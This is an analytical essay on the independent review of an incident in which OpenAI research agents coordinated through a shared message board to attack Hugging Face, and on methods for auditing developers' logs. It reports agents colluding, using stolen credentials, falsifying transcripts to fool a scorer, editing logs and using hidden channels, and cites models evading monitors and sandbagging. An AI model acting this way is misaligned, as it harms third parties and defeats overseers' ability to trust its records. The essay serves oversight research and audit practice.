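OpenAI had asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions METR had put forward in late July, when it proposed how outsiders should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wanted investigators to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. It accepted that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. Its agreement with OpenAI was for a narrower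 inquiry, which left out training, remedies, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Training is probably the most serious omission. OpenAI reports that agents were already leaving each other notes in the package store during training in May, and that the research agents that built the July board were trained while such notes were possible. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Either fact might explain why agents used the board so readily, but the investigators had no mandate to investigate this.

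The reviewers also couldn't test this on the model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident and said that its own researchers had no access. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant nobody could check whether HPIM still cheated when given a solvable task or told that the scorer would not read its transcript.

The agreement also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the package store then, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which supports the end date for that attack. But agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* highlights a remark in OpenAI's report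 that a model from the Astra family was involved in this later attack, though not the version OpenAI meant to release. Platformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who doubts that agents set up hidden copies of themselves inside OpenAI after 12 July but thinks the public evidence can't rule it out. An outside review of the logs from the week after 13 July might have settled the question.

Some events happened during the period under review but were outside the agreed questions. On 27 June, eleven days before the July message board began, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. OpenAI writes that staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board, and that the on-call team advised that the run did not have to be stopped. The team's reasons for that advice, and what it told its managers, matter a great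 deal for judging OpenAI's safeguards. The agreement excluded both the safeguards and the quality of the company's investigation, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account.

The two organisations published their reports on the same day, 26 August. OpenAI had read the investigators' report and drew on it, but the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and had no remit to confirm its claims.

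### Redactions

The agreement let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on how to describe the kind of information removed. According to a statement at the start of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions except where the text notes a redaction.

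That statement is more useful than no statement, because the investigators had seen the missing passages and could have refused to sign it. But it covers only what mattered for their conclusions, which concerned seven questions. A passage about weak safeguards could be very important to a regulator without affecting those conclusions.

The largest cut was to the agents' reasoning. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages from chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. They used a second kind of bracket where they were unsure what the agent had meant. One of the remaining quotations reads "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", while a paraphrased passage about a successful test of a falsified transcript reduces the agent's reaction to the word "excitement".

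Readers who doubt the investigators' interpretation can check it against at most 30 original passages, all chosen from transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens. This matters little for most of the report, because the times, messages and actions don't depend on an agent's exact words, but it matters more for the claim that agents knew the attack was wrong and joined anyway.

Other redactions removed steps in a calculation. To check their estimate of missing activity, the investigators calculated what share of the agents' running time container resets had wiped. They got 7.5 percent, judged that too high, and lowered it to 3 to 4 percent. OpenAI redacted both the method for estimating how long resets lasted and the reasons for lowering the result. The lower figure agrees with the message tracing, but readers can't follow how the investigators reached it. OpenAI also had them leave out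 details of how it trained HPIM, and they withheld some of the search terms behind the first 285 transcripts because those terms named companies not yet publicly linked to the incident.

OpenAI commented on the drafts as well as redacting them, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, they write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive claims. A reader can reasonably trust the report's counts but has reason to be a little more cautious about its descriptive wording.

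### How people received it

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for outside investigations, and praised OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still under way. Greenblatt thinks they worked out the overall story and understood well how the agents reasoned on some important topics. But he believes that incidents are getting harder to understand faster than AI tools are getting better at explaining them. He also believes this incident was easier to understand than future ones may be, because the agents still reasoned in ordinary language.

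Cotra went further, writing in a personal capacity that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The investigation did not test her forecast. Platformer used her remarks to argue that companies should slow down.

The main complaint in the news article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) is that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents, an omission that neither expansion of the records had brought out. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, which a company may use unchanged or rewrite. Wijk and colleagues confirm that the instructions forbade other approaches, which answers part of the complaint, but a reader would need the full wording to judge whether anything in it encouraged the agents to persist at all costs.

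The harshest critics object to calling the investigation "independent". OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the records and the computing power, and could redact the result. METR and Redwood took no payment, but their future access depends on OpenAI, which can decline to invite them again. Some critics add that three people and six days were far too few for an incident of this size. They also say that once the investigators realised the agents' habit of communicating had begun before the agreed dates, they should have insisted on records from that earlier period or withdrawn.

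The criticism of the scope is right, and the investigators listed most of these limits themselves. The argument that they should have withdrawn is weaker. Their only leverage was what they would say about the gaps, and this is plausibly why they received the last thousand transcripts. If they had withdrawn after the first visit, the public would have had OpenAI's report without the work that informed it, and nobody outside the company would have known that the first selection of transcripts contained less than a third of the attack.

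## What raw logs leave uncertain

By their third visit, Wijk and colleagues had transcripts from nearly every agent that used the message board, and OpenAI attested that it had redacted nothing. But the investigators could read only a small part of the transcripts themselves, some events were missing, and agents had falsified parts of the record. Even a complete and accurate transcript left doubt about why an agent had acted.

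### More text than people can read

OpenAI redacted exact figures for the length of the transcripts, but many ran to several million tokens. Suppose the average was only one million. At three quarters of a word per token, a person who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 32 years to read all 1,300 once:

(1,300 × 1,000,000 × 0.75) ÷ (250 × 60 × 2,000) ≈ 32

At the highest rate limit OpenAI gave the investigators, AI agents could in principle read the same text in under four minutes. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. For each behaviour they were looking for, such as trying to warn a human, Sol read every transcript in chunks it could take in at once. It listed the relevant entries in each chunk, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample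 of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. These write-ups and other analyses came to well over a thousand pages.

The investigators had in effect made their own review package by having an AI select and summarise the logs. They controlled the questions, which is an advantage over a developer's package, but the AI made mistakes. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early draft of a chart, and that they didn't notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search designed to find falsified transcripts also missed some, including one from the agent that founded the message board.

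A person who reads the search results can spot false alarms but not missed cases, as with a keyword search. The search for agents that considered warning a human returned ten results, but only three to six were real cases. The finding that no agent tried to warn anyone is weaker than it sounds, because the investigators do not estimate how many attempts the search would have missed.

Spot checks were slow because a message or a line of reasoning often made no sense without a lot of context. The agents' write-ups were also hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. Greenblatt adds that a single analysis agent could process only a tiny fraction of the data, and that the agents' explanations were often overconfident. The investigators believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say they could not have done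 the same work without AI in the time they had.

AI-assisted analysis was easier to trust when the investigators could test it against known answers. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the times of individual actions. With a lot of help from analysis agents, the investigators built a program that found moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times in between. They then hid known times one by one and had the program estimate them. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent of estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions as a separate check. The tests are less informative about stretches with few known times, but they give readers a measured error rate, which most of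 the other AI analysis lacks.

### An analyst from the same model

About 5 percent of the agents involved in the incident ran on Sol, the same model that was reading the evidence. Sol had therefore cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have. They also worried that reading transcripts full of collusion might make Sol more likely to collude.

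The investigators noticed that Sol, when used as an analysis agent, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it said the first account might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

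Having the same model review the transcripts again is a poor check on this kind of bias. A different company's model might not share the bias, but OpenAI would probably be reluctant to send its raw transcripts to a competitor's servers. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model would probably analyze them less well.

### Events that left no record

One agent found messages on the board that it had apparently written but didn't remember sending. A container reset had wiped its memory of them and the part of its transcript where it sent them. Of the 100 messages the investigators traced on their third visit, two fell in transcript gaps like this one. Three more appeared after the sending agent's transcript had ended, one of them two hours later.

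Security fixes can also destroy evidence. On 6 July, after an agent had gained administrator access to the package store, OpenAI sensibly switched to a fresh copy of the store. According to OpenAI, this erased the messages agents had left on an earlier board there. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, so they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July.

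Agents also communicated through channels that nobody had thought to copy. The investigators searched for these channels but missed one, which they found only when they searched for agents deleting messages. They think these channels carried a small minority of the relevant communication. That is probably right, since the transcripts would usually show an agent using another channel, but they can't give a precise figure because they may not have found every channel.

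Sometimes the logs contain an event but not its cause. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them, but they don't know which, and they didn't examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm it. A safeguard worked if OpenAI noticed the attack and stopped the agents, but Hugging Face was just lucky if they stopped for an unrelated reason. An agent's transcript may end without showing why it stopped, though the records of the system that starts and stops the runs might settle the question.

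### Records that agents had altered

The figure of about 7 percent for falsified transcripts is a minimum, because the search missed some. A hash can reveal changes made after recording, but it would not have exposed these entries, which were already false when the system recorded them.

The investigators looked for alterations subtler or more extensive than the small, obvious tests and found none. They argue that if agents had progressed from small tests to alterations that left no trace, some cases of intermediate severity should have turned up, because the gap between the two is wide. They also saw no messages on the board announcing such a success, though they didn't search for these thoroughly.

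The argument from intermediate cases is the strongest, because these agents improved their methods by sharing results and testing one another's work. It would be weaker for a single agent that made a large advance and didn't share it. In the cases the investigators saw, agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people, and a separate search found no sign that they had manipulated their chains of thought. So even where the recorded output is false, a reader can often find reasoning in which the agent discusses the alteration.

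Agents also tried to edit records, and changed some logs they could reach. OpenAI's system produced the transcripts by a different route, and the investigators saw no successful edits to them up to 13 July. The investigators are less sure about the message board, because agents had gained administrator access to the system hosting it by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. They think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy to check.

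### A chain of thought as evidence

During the attack, one agent wrote in its chain of thought: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This is good evidence that the agent had registered the rule, especially since many other agents wrote similar things. It is weaker evidence of why the agent acted, because the written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the action.

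Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it does match. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can fail to, each of which needs its own test:

| How the text can mislead | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer and writes a justification for it | Add something that changes the answer, such as a hint, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
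| The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing, but the words don't reflect that computation | Alter or remove parts of the reasoning and see whether performance drops as expected |
| The model hides information in its choice or order of words (steganography) | Reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning and see whether performance drops |

A reviewer can't run any of these tests on a log alone, because each requires running the model again under changed conditions. OpenAI had shut down HPIM, the main model in the attack, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't have run them even with a perfect set of transcripts.

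*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites work that used models' activations to show that they often commit to an answer early and that the rest of their reasoning is for show. But an unfaithful chain of thought can still help a reviewer detect misbehaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports two case studies across three open-weight models. In one, a monitor could tell whether a hint from an authority had changed the model's answer, although seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. In the other, on security flaws, the researchers found relevant information inside the model and evidence that it influenced the output, but a monitor that had the correct answer for reference did no better than always guessing the most common category.

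The Hugging Face investigation relied on chains of thought to explain the agents' motives. An analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' records. When required to choose one main motive for each, the analysis agent chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators thought the two motives were often hard to separate, and they didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. The exact split therefore deserves much less confidence than their conclusion that agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. That conclusion is plausible because the agents already knew how to produce the flag for any task and had less need to steal answers.

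Newer models may reveal less in their reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it acknowledged that monitors were less able to detect misbehaviour in Astra than in Sol. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. It found no evidence of steganography, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Even so, OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

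Davies and Bearman add that, according to Astra's system card, the model can do a much wider range of tasks without a chain of thought. They also report that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible. They say no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending its reported design until people can't read the models' reasoning at all.

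Lower monitorability mainly weakens conclusions drawn from a clean record. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an agent knowingly broke a rule, then reads its chain of thought and finds no sign of this. If agents that knowingly break rules reveal it 80 percent of the time, and others never appear to, the chance falls to about 2 percent:

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 0.02

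If they reveal it 40 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 6 percent. An explicit admission is still strong evidence in either case, particularly when the agent's actions are consistent with it.

### Other people's data

In the Hugging Face attack, agents posted working credentials, private database records and private code repositories on the message board. A full copy of the board therefore exposes stolen data to the investigators and the AI agents that read it for them. Some of that data may belong to people and companies that have never dealt with OpenAI. Masking the data would protect its owners, but it could also hide what the agents took.

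Reviewing raw logs raises greater privacy concerns when they come from a product in public use. If the 6,300 runs in the earlier example of random sampling were customers' sessions, the reviewer would have to go through thousands of innocent people's work to find one or two serious cases. Having an AI read the logs first would reduce how much human reviewers see, but the AI would still process everyone's data, and its mistakes would affect whose sessions a person opened.

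This problem will probably grow as developers monitor more. OpenAI now runs misalignment monitoring on all external use of Astra that involves tools. That makes OpenAI more likely to notice an agent misbehaving, but to learn how often the monitor misses misbehavior, an outside reviewer would need to see some of the sessions it did not flag.

Davies and Bearman would give raw chains of thought only to qualified third parties, such as embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers, because rivals could train models on the text and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The restriction would also help protect users, whose private details can appear in a model's reasoning.

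### Using a summary to read the log

A reviewer whose logs would take decades to read needs a summary to decide where to start, and needs the logs to check it. The summary works best when every claim in it cites specific records. In the version of the invented case where A17 succeeded after three refusals, the summary might read "A17 downloaded an answer file on its fourth attempt (run 0412, 02:09 to 02:17)". The reviewer can then open that run, count the refusals and read what A17 was doing before and after.

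Greenblatt and his colleagues asked their analysis agents for an argument with evidence that was clear enough for a person to check. OpenAI has done something similar for the public. Davies and Bearman note that its report on another case of misbehaving agents included plain-language interpretations of the agents' reasoning alongside the hard-to-read originals. Readers who doubt an interpretation can compare it with the original.

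A reviewer can test a summary by checking a random sample of its claims. If one in ten is wrong, checking 20 will catch at least one error about 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), provided the reviewer recognises an error on seeing it. But checking claims doesn't reveal what the summary omits. A summary that never mentioned PHASEONE[big], the agent that organised much of the cheating, could still have cited a real record for every sentence. The reviewer therefore also needs to open records that the summary doesn't cite. At the reading speed above, a single transcript of a million tokens would take 50 hours to read, so Wijk and colleagues read some randomly chosen passages instead.

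## How reviewers ask for deeper evidence and test what they get

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack asked OpenAI how it had chosen the first batch of transcripts and warned that they could not draw firm conclusions without knowing. They received most of their transcripts only after that. A reviewer can ask on the first day how the records were chosen. This is one of ten steps for getting and testing records. Financial auditors already use most of these steps, and nearly all of them need the developer's cooperation.

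### Questions, inventory and selection rule

The reviewer first settles on the questions and lists, for each one, the records that could show a favourable answer is wrong. This list shows which questions the evidence on offer can't settle. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo Research agreed in November to assess at OpenAI, all about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. To test whether models have attempted subversion, Apollo needs logs of internal use from every place where an attempt could have happened. Those logs would be little help in testing whether training encouraged subversion. For that,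 Apollo needs the training data and the rules for scoring the model's answers.

Fixed questions can also exclude issues the reviewer discovers later. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood did not cover how the company handled an early alert about the agents' message boards. Reviewers should therefore ask for the right to add questions when they find something new in the records.

The reviewer then asks for an inventory of records that lists every system that recorded the activity, the fields each one keeps, the dates it covers, who maintains it and when it deletes old data. An inventory can reveal a better record than the one the developer offered, such as the log of the program that starts and stops agents. It should include records that no longer exist, because missing records matter as much as surviving ones. The reviewer should also ask the developer to suspend automatic deletion immediately.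 In large companies, inventories are often incomplete because the person writing one doesn't know about every system, so the reviewer should keep comparing the list with the system names that appear in transcripts and conversations.

For each dataset, the reviewer asks for the exact selection rule: the text of the search, the systems it covered, the date it ran, how many records it searched and returned, and what staff removed afterwards. A description in words is not enough. For example, OpenAI's description of its first search in the Hugging Face investigation doesn't explain why a later, apparently narrower search returned about four times as many transcripts. Even the exact rule only suggests what kind of case the search missed. The reviewer has to look outside the results to find out how many cases it missed.

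### Sampling, tracing and recomputing

A reviewer can estimate what the search missed by randomly sampling the records it did not return, provided the developer can't influence the draw. The developer first sends a numbered list of all runs, or a hash of that list if it is sensitive. The reviewer then chooses which records to check, using a random number that nobody could have predicted, such as the next day's lottery result. If the developer learned the choices before sending the list, it could remove an unfavorable run and renumber the rest. This procedure can't catch a run that was never on the list.

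To find missing runs, the reviewer checks whether a sample of transfers in the network gateway's record also appears in the agent log. The reviewer also checks downloads in the log against the gateway's record to find invented or wrongly recorded entries. If all 50 transfers in a sample from the gateway's record match, the log could still lack up to about 6 percent of transfers, at 95 percent confidence.

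Tracing works best from a source that the developer does not control. Hugging Face's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. An investigator could draw 100 of these actions at random and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. This would test whether any agents attacked Hugging Face without using the message board. The test would miss anything Hugging Face's systems failed to record, and OpenAI would need Hugging Face's help to run it.

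The reviewer can also write a query and have the developer's staff run it. This lets the reviewer recompute a total without taking the database away, and use their own search terms instead of the developer's. The result can be wrong if the reviewer misunderstands the database's layout or if staff run the query on an already filtered copy. Including a case whose answer is known is a partial safeguard. For example, if a query about downloads doesn't return A17's run, its total can't be trusted.

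Finally, the reviewer picks a few values and asks to see them in the system that first received them. For A17, that means opening the original row on screen and checking that it shows 48,213 bytes at 02:17:41. Such checks catch cut-off fields, time zone errors and edits made during export, but not entries that were false from the start, like the tool outputs that agents faked during the Hugging Face attack. They also prove little if the supposed original is itself a copy.

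### Staff and attestations

Interviews are the best way to learn about unwritten habits and records missing from every inventory. They can also lead reviewers to internal criticism. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it received an unredacted draft of an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, so it could see how Anthropic's own staff had assessed the case. Reviewers can look for similar documents by asking staff who inside the company has already criticised the claim and whether they wrote the criticism down.

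Interviewees can misremember, protect colleagues, repeat what they have heard in meetings, or sincerely report something they can't measure. In METR's November report on Anthropic, staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these ratings came from informal Slack polls and interviews. METR's own estimate of the speed-up, based on benchmark scores, was about 1.9 times. The figures measure different things, and a worker can be far more productive at a task without speeding up the whole company much. But a reviewer who had only the interviews might have reported a much larger speed-up. It helps to ask each person which record would confirm their account, and then to request that record.

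When no check is possible, the reviewer can ask for an attestation, a formal statement by the developer that something is true, such as OpenAI's assurance that its transcripts were unredacted. An attestation makes a named person responsible for a precise claim, and that person may look for problems before signing, but the attestation itself doesn't detect any. It fails if the signatory doesn't know the answer or the wording is loose. For example, a company that never searched for other incidents could truthfully say, "We are not aware of other incidents." A useful attestation therefore includes who checked, what they searched and when.

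Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that the report leaves out evidence on some point, but not whether OpenAI declined because the employee was wrong or because they were right.

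### Reporting what the developer refused

The last step is to list in the published report what the reviewer asked for, what the developer refused, and which findings are weaker as a result. Jurkovic and colleagues open their review of Anthropic's misalignment claims by calling it "relatively lightweight" and saying that they were engaged before Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators. They also disclose that they made minor changes after Anthropic commented on their draft. Readers can tell from these few lines not to treat the review as an investigation of Anthropic's records.

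A reviewer can also tell readers whether the developer was right to withhold information. METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to the pilot report were justified on balance by the reasons Anthropic gave publicly, and that the public version marked them accurately. It also found the evidence reasonably complete.

Lists of refusals are inadequate when they are vague or when the reviewer never asked for the records. A reader can't tell from "access was limited in some respects" whether the missing records could have reversed a finding. A reviewer who expects a refusal may also avoid asking in order to keep relations friendly, and then the report has no refusal to disclose. Putting every request in writing, with a date, makes that omission harder.

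### A model request

In the invented case, A17's developer ran 40,000 agents in March and sent the reviewer 300 transcripts that mention one file host. The reviewer might reply as follows:

> We want to know how many coding runs between 1 and 31 March (UTC) downloaded material from any outside host while the network rule forbade it. Please suspend today the automatic deletion of the records listed below. Please answer each item by 4 May. If you refuse an item, please tell us why and whether you can offer the alternative.

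| Item | Request | Alternative if the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every system that recorded these runs, with fields, dates and retention periods, including records you have deleted or overwritten | A call with the engineer who maintains the logs |
| Selection rule | The exact search behind the 300 transcripts, the number of runs it covered, and anything you removed afterwards | We read the search text on your premises |
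| List of runs | The number, start time and end time of every run in March, and daily totals for February and April | A hash of the list and a signed statement of its length |
| Random sample | Full transcripts, with chains of thought, of 300 runs that the search did not return. We will draw them after we receive the list or its hash | Only the tool calls from those runs, which we read on your premises |
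| Fields | Time to the second, run, agent, task, tool, full input, full output, bytes transferred, destination, and the network rule in force | Codes in place of host names, with the same code for the same host throughout |
| Tracing | The agent-log rows for 50 outbound transfers that we choose from the gateway's record, and the gateway entries for 50 downloads that we choose from the agent log | Your staff match them while we watch |
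| Query | A count, by agent and day, of successful transfers to hosts outside your network, which you run on the original database. The result must include run 0412 | Daily totals, with the text of the query you ran |
| Originals | Twenty rows of our choice, opened in the system that first stored them | Five rows, by screen share |
| Interviews | The person who ran the search and the engineer on call on 4 March, separately and without their managers | Written answers from each |
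| Attestation | A named officer states that the inventory and list of runs are complete, and how they checked | None; we will report the refusal |

> Our report will list every item you refuse, your reason, and the finding that it weakens.

The daily totals for February and April don't show what any agent did, but a sudden drop at the end of February might mean that somebody moved runs out of the period under review. The alternatives are less convenient or less detailed, but the reviewer still chooses the records, so a developer who accepts only the alternatives can't pick which 300 runs the reviewer sees.

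The sample is probably the weakest item, because 300 clean runs can't rule out a rare behaviour. The query on the gateway's transfers is much better for finding rare cases, and the sample mainly tests whether the query misses something.

### METR's two proposals

Much of this procedure concerns existing records, but METR has asked for more because records alone seldom show why an agent misbehaved. In late July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. METR's questions included some beyond the seven that OpenAI later agreed to, mostly about training and remedies. According to The Decoder, METR also wanted to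 know which safeguards were running and whether the misbehaviour had appeared suddenly.

METR asked to run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, to get complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents had worked, to interview staff, and to run classifiers over the training data. Each classifier would be an AI model that is given a written description of the behaviour and labels each training record by whether the behaviour occurs in it. Counting the labels would estimate how often agents had done something similar in training, though the classifier's errors would carry over into the count. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR got only the transcripts and the interviews.

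METR suggested ablation tests for still deeper investigations. In these tests, researchers remove part of the training data, train again, and see whether the behaviour goes away. Ablation tests give the strongest evidence of a cause on METR's list, because researchers change one thing and observe the result. They are also likely to be the most expensive, since some of the training has to be repeated. A smaller or shorter repeat may not behave like the original.

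In October, METR proposed what it calls alignment assessments, which don't depend on an incident having occurred. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR is trying to set out a comprehensive way to learn the worst outcomes that a developer's agents could plausibly cause. Ideally, METR wants reviewers who run their own experiments on unreleased models to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including access to the training code and the company's simulation tools.

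Access to code would answer some questions that transcripts cannot. For example, the agents feared that the ExploitGym scorer checked transcripts for cheating. Wijk and colleagues understood that it did not, but they could not confirm this. A reviewer with access to the scorer's code could probably have confirmed it in an afternoon. The reviewer could also have run the agents again with and without such a check to see whether it changed their behavior.

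OpenAI's November agreements give assessors some of this. The company lists source code, model checkpoints (versions saved during training), training data and monitoring systems among the resources it may provide, depending on what each assessment needs. But Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment will be less expansive than METR proposed. According to the public description, METR will get "agreed access". Readers would need a list of refused items to know which parts of the proposal OpenAI turned down.

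### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried a broad assessment before the Hugging Face attack. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for access to their internal models and for non-public information about how they used and controlled their agents, and all four agreed. The report concerns the risk that agents deliberately cause harm inside an AI company. Its six main findings cover what harm agents could do, why they might try, and whether the company's controls would stop them.

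METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some broke out of closed test environments or gave themselves permissions they were not supposed to have, and others made up results or tried to hide what they had done. The incidents are strong evidence that this happens at leading companies, but reviewers can't calculate a rate without the total number of agent runs. The count is also a minimum unless someone searched every record at all four companies, which would have been an enormous task.

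METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR would publish, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. This approval step protects secrets and probably helped persuade four competitors to take part. But readers can't use the public report to compare the companies fairly, because a company that approved the release of more evidence might look worse than one that approved less.

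In a June progress report, METR (2026) wrote that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it state a bound on risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. This is a claim about METR's confidence, which outsiders can't test without the non-public evidence. METR also argued that assessing a company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument, because no assessment tied to a public release would have covered HPIM, which OpenAI never meant to release.

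### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic investigated its own models' intrusions first. On 30 July it disclosed three cybersecurity tests in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet. In August it found a fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into other organisations' systems in January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. In these tests, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

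An outside reviewer could hardly check this search by random sampling. If each incident occupied one transcript, a sample of a million transcripts would have less than a 1 percent chance of including any of the four. Searching chains of thought for signs of guilt would also work badly, since a model that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to think it is breaking into anything. It would be better to start from the network's records, list every connection from a supposedly sealed test to an outside address, and trace each one to a transcript. The reviewer should also ask why the search behind the July disclosure missed an incident from January, because the same fault might have caused it to miss others.

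As of late November 2026, METR does not appear to have published an investigation of these incidents or described the access it had for one. METR's 5 November report covers the pace of development at Anthropic, and the Indian Express describes it as separate from METR's probe into the hacking incidents.

The access METR now has at Anthropic would suit such an investigation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", meant to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages employees to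 talk to them as they would to colleagues, and METR may publish its own assessments of incidents. With tools like these, METR could run many of its queries itself instead of asking staff to, but it would still need to confirm that the tools show all the relevant records.

Deeper access has led METR to disagree with Anthropic on one point. After an assessment using extensive non-public data, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

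### How financial auditors handle company records

Financial auditors have dealt with company-made evidence for much longer than AI reviewers have. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies publicly traded in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, requires auditors who use information produced by the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over both. Auditors must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for their purpose.

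Suppose an auditor wants to know how many customers are late in paying. The company supplies a list of unpaid invoices, sorted by age. The auditor compares its total with the company's main ledger, checks some of the listed dates against the invoices, and checks whether the sales behind some shipping documents appear in the records. The shipping documents can reveal sales that the company left out of both the list and the ledger, which the other two checks would miss.

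AS 1105 also treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as generally more reliable than evidence from inside, and original documents as more reliable than copies. Asking employees is not enough on its own to support a conclusion about an important item. Under another PCAOB standard, AS 2805, auditors must obtain written representations from management, the equivalent of an attestation, but can't substitute them for other necessary procedures. If management refuses to provide them, the auditor can't give a clean opinion.

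Under a third standard, AS 3105, an auditor who cannot gather enough evidence because of a restriction may have to qualify the opinion, which means approving the accounts except for the part in question. If the gap is too serious for that, the auditor disclaims an opinion, stating that the audit was not sufficient to support one. The auditor should ordinarily disclaim when the company itself imposed a significant restriction.

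Applying this rule to AI reviews would have changed little in the Hugging Face investigation's first draft, which already came close to a disclaimer. It would matter more for reviewers who reach an overall verdict after a developer has refused them important records, because they would have to leave the refused area out of the verdict or decline to give one. US securities regulators generally won't accept a listed company's accounts if they carry a disclaimer, but an AI developer that receives the equivalent from METR can still release its model.

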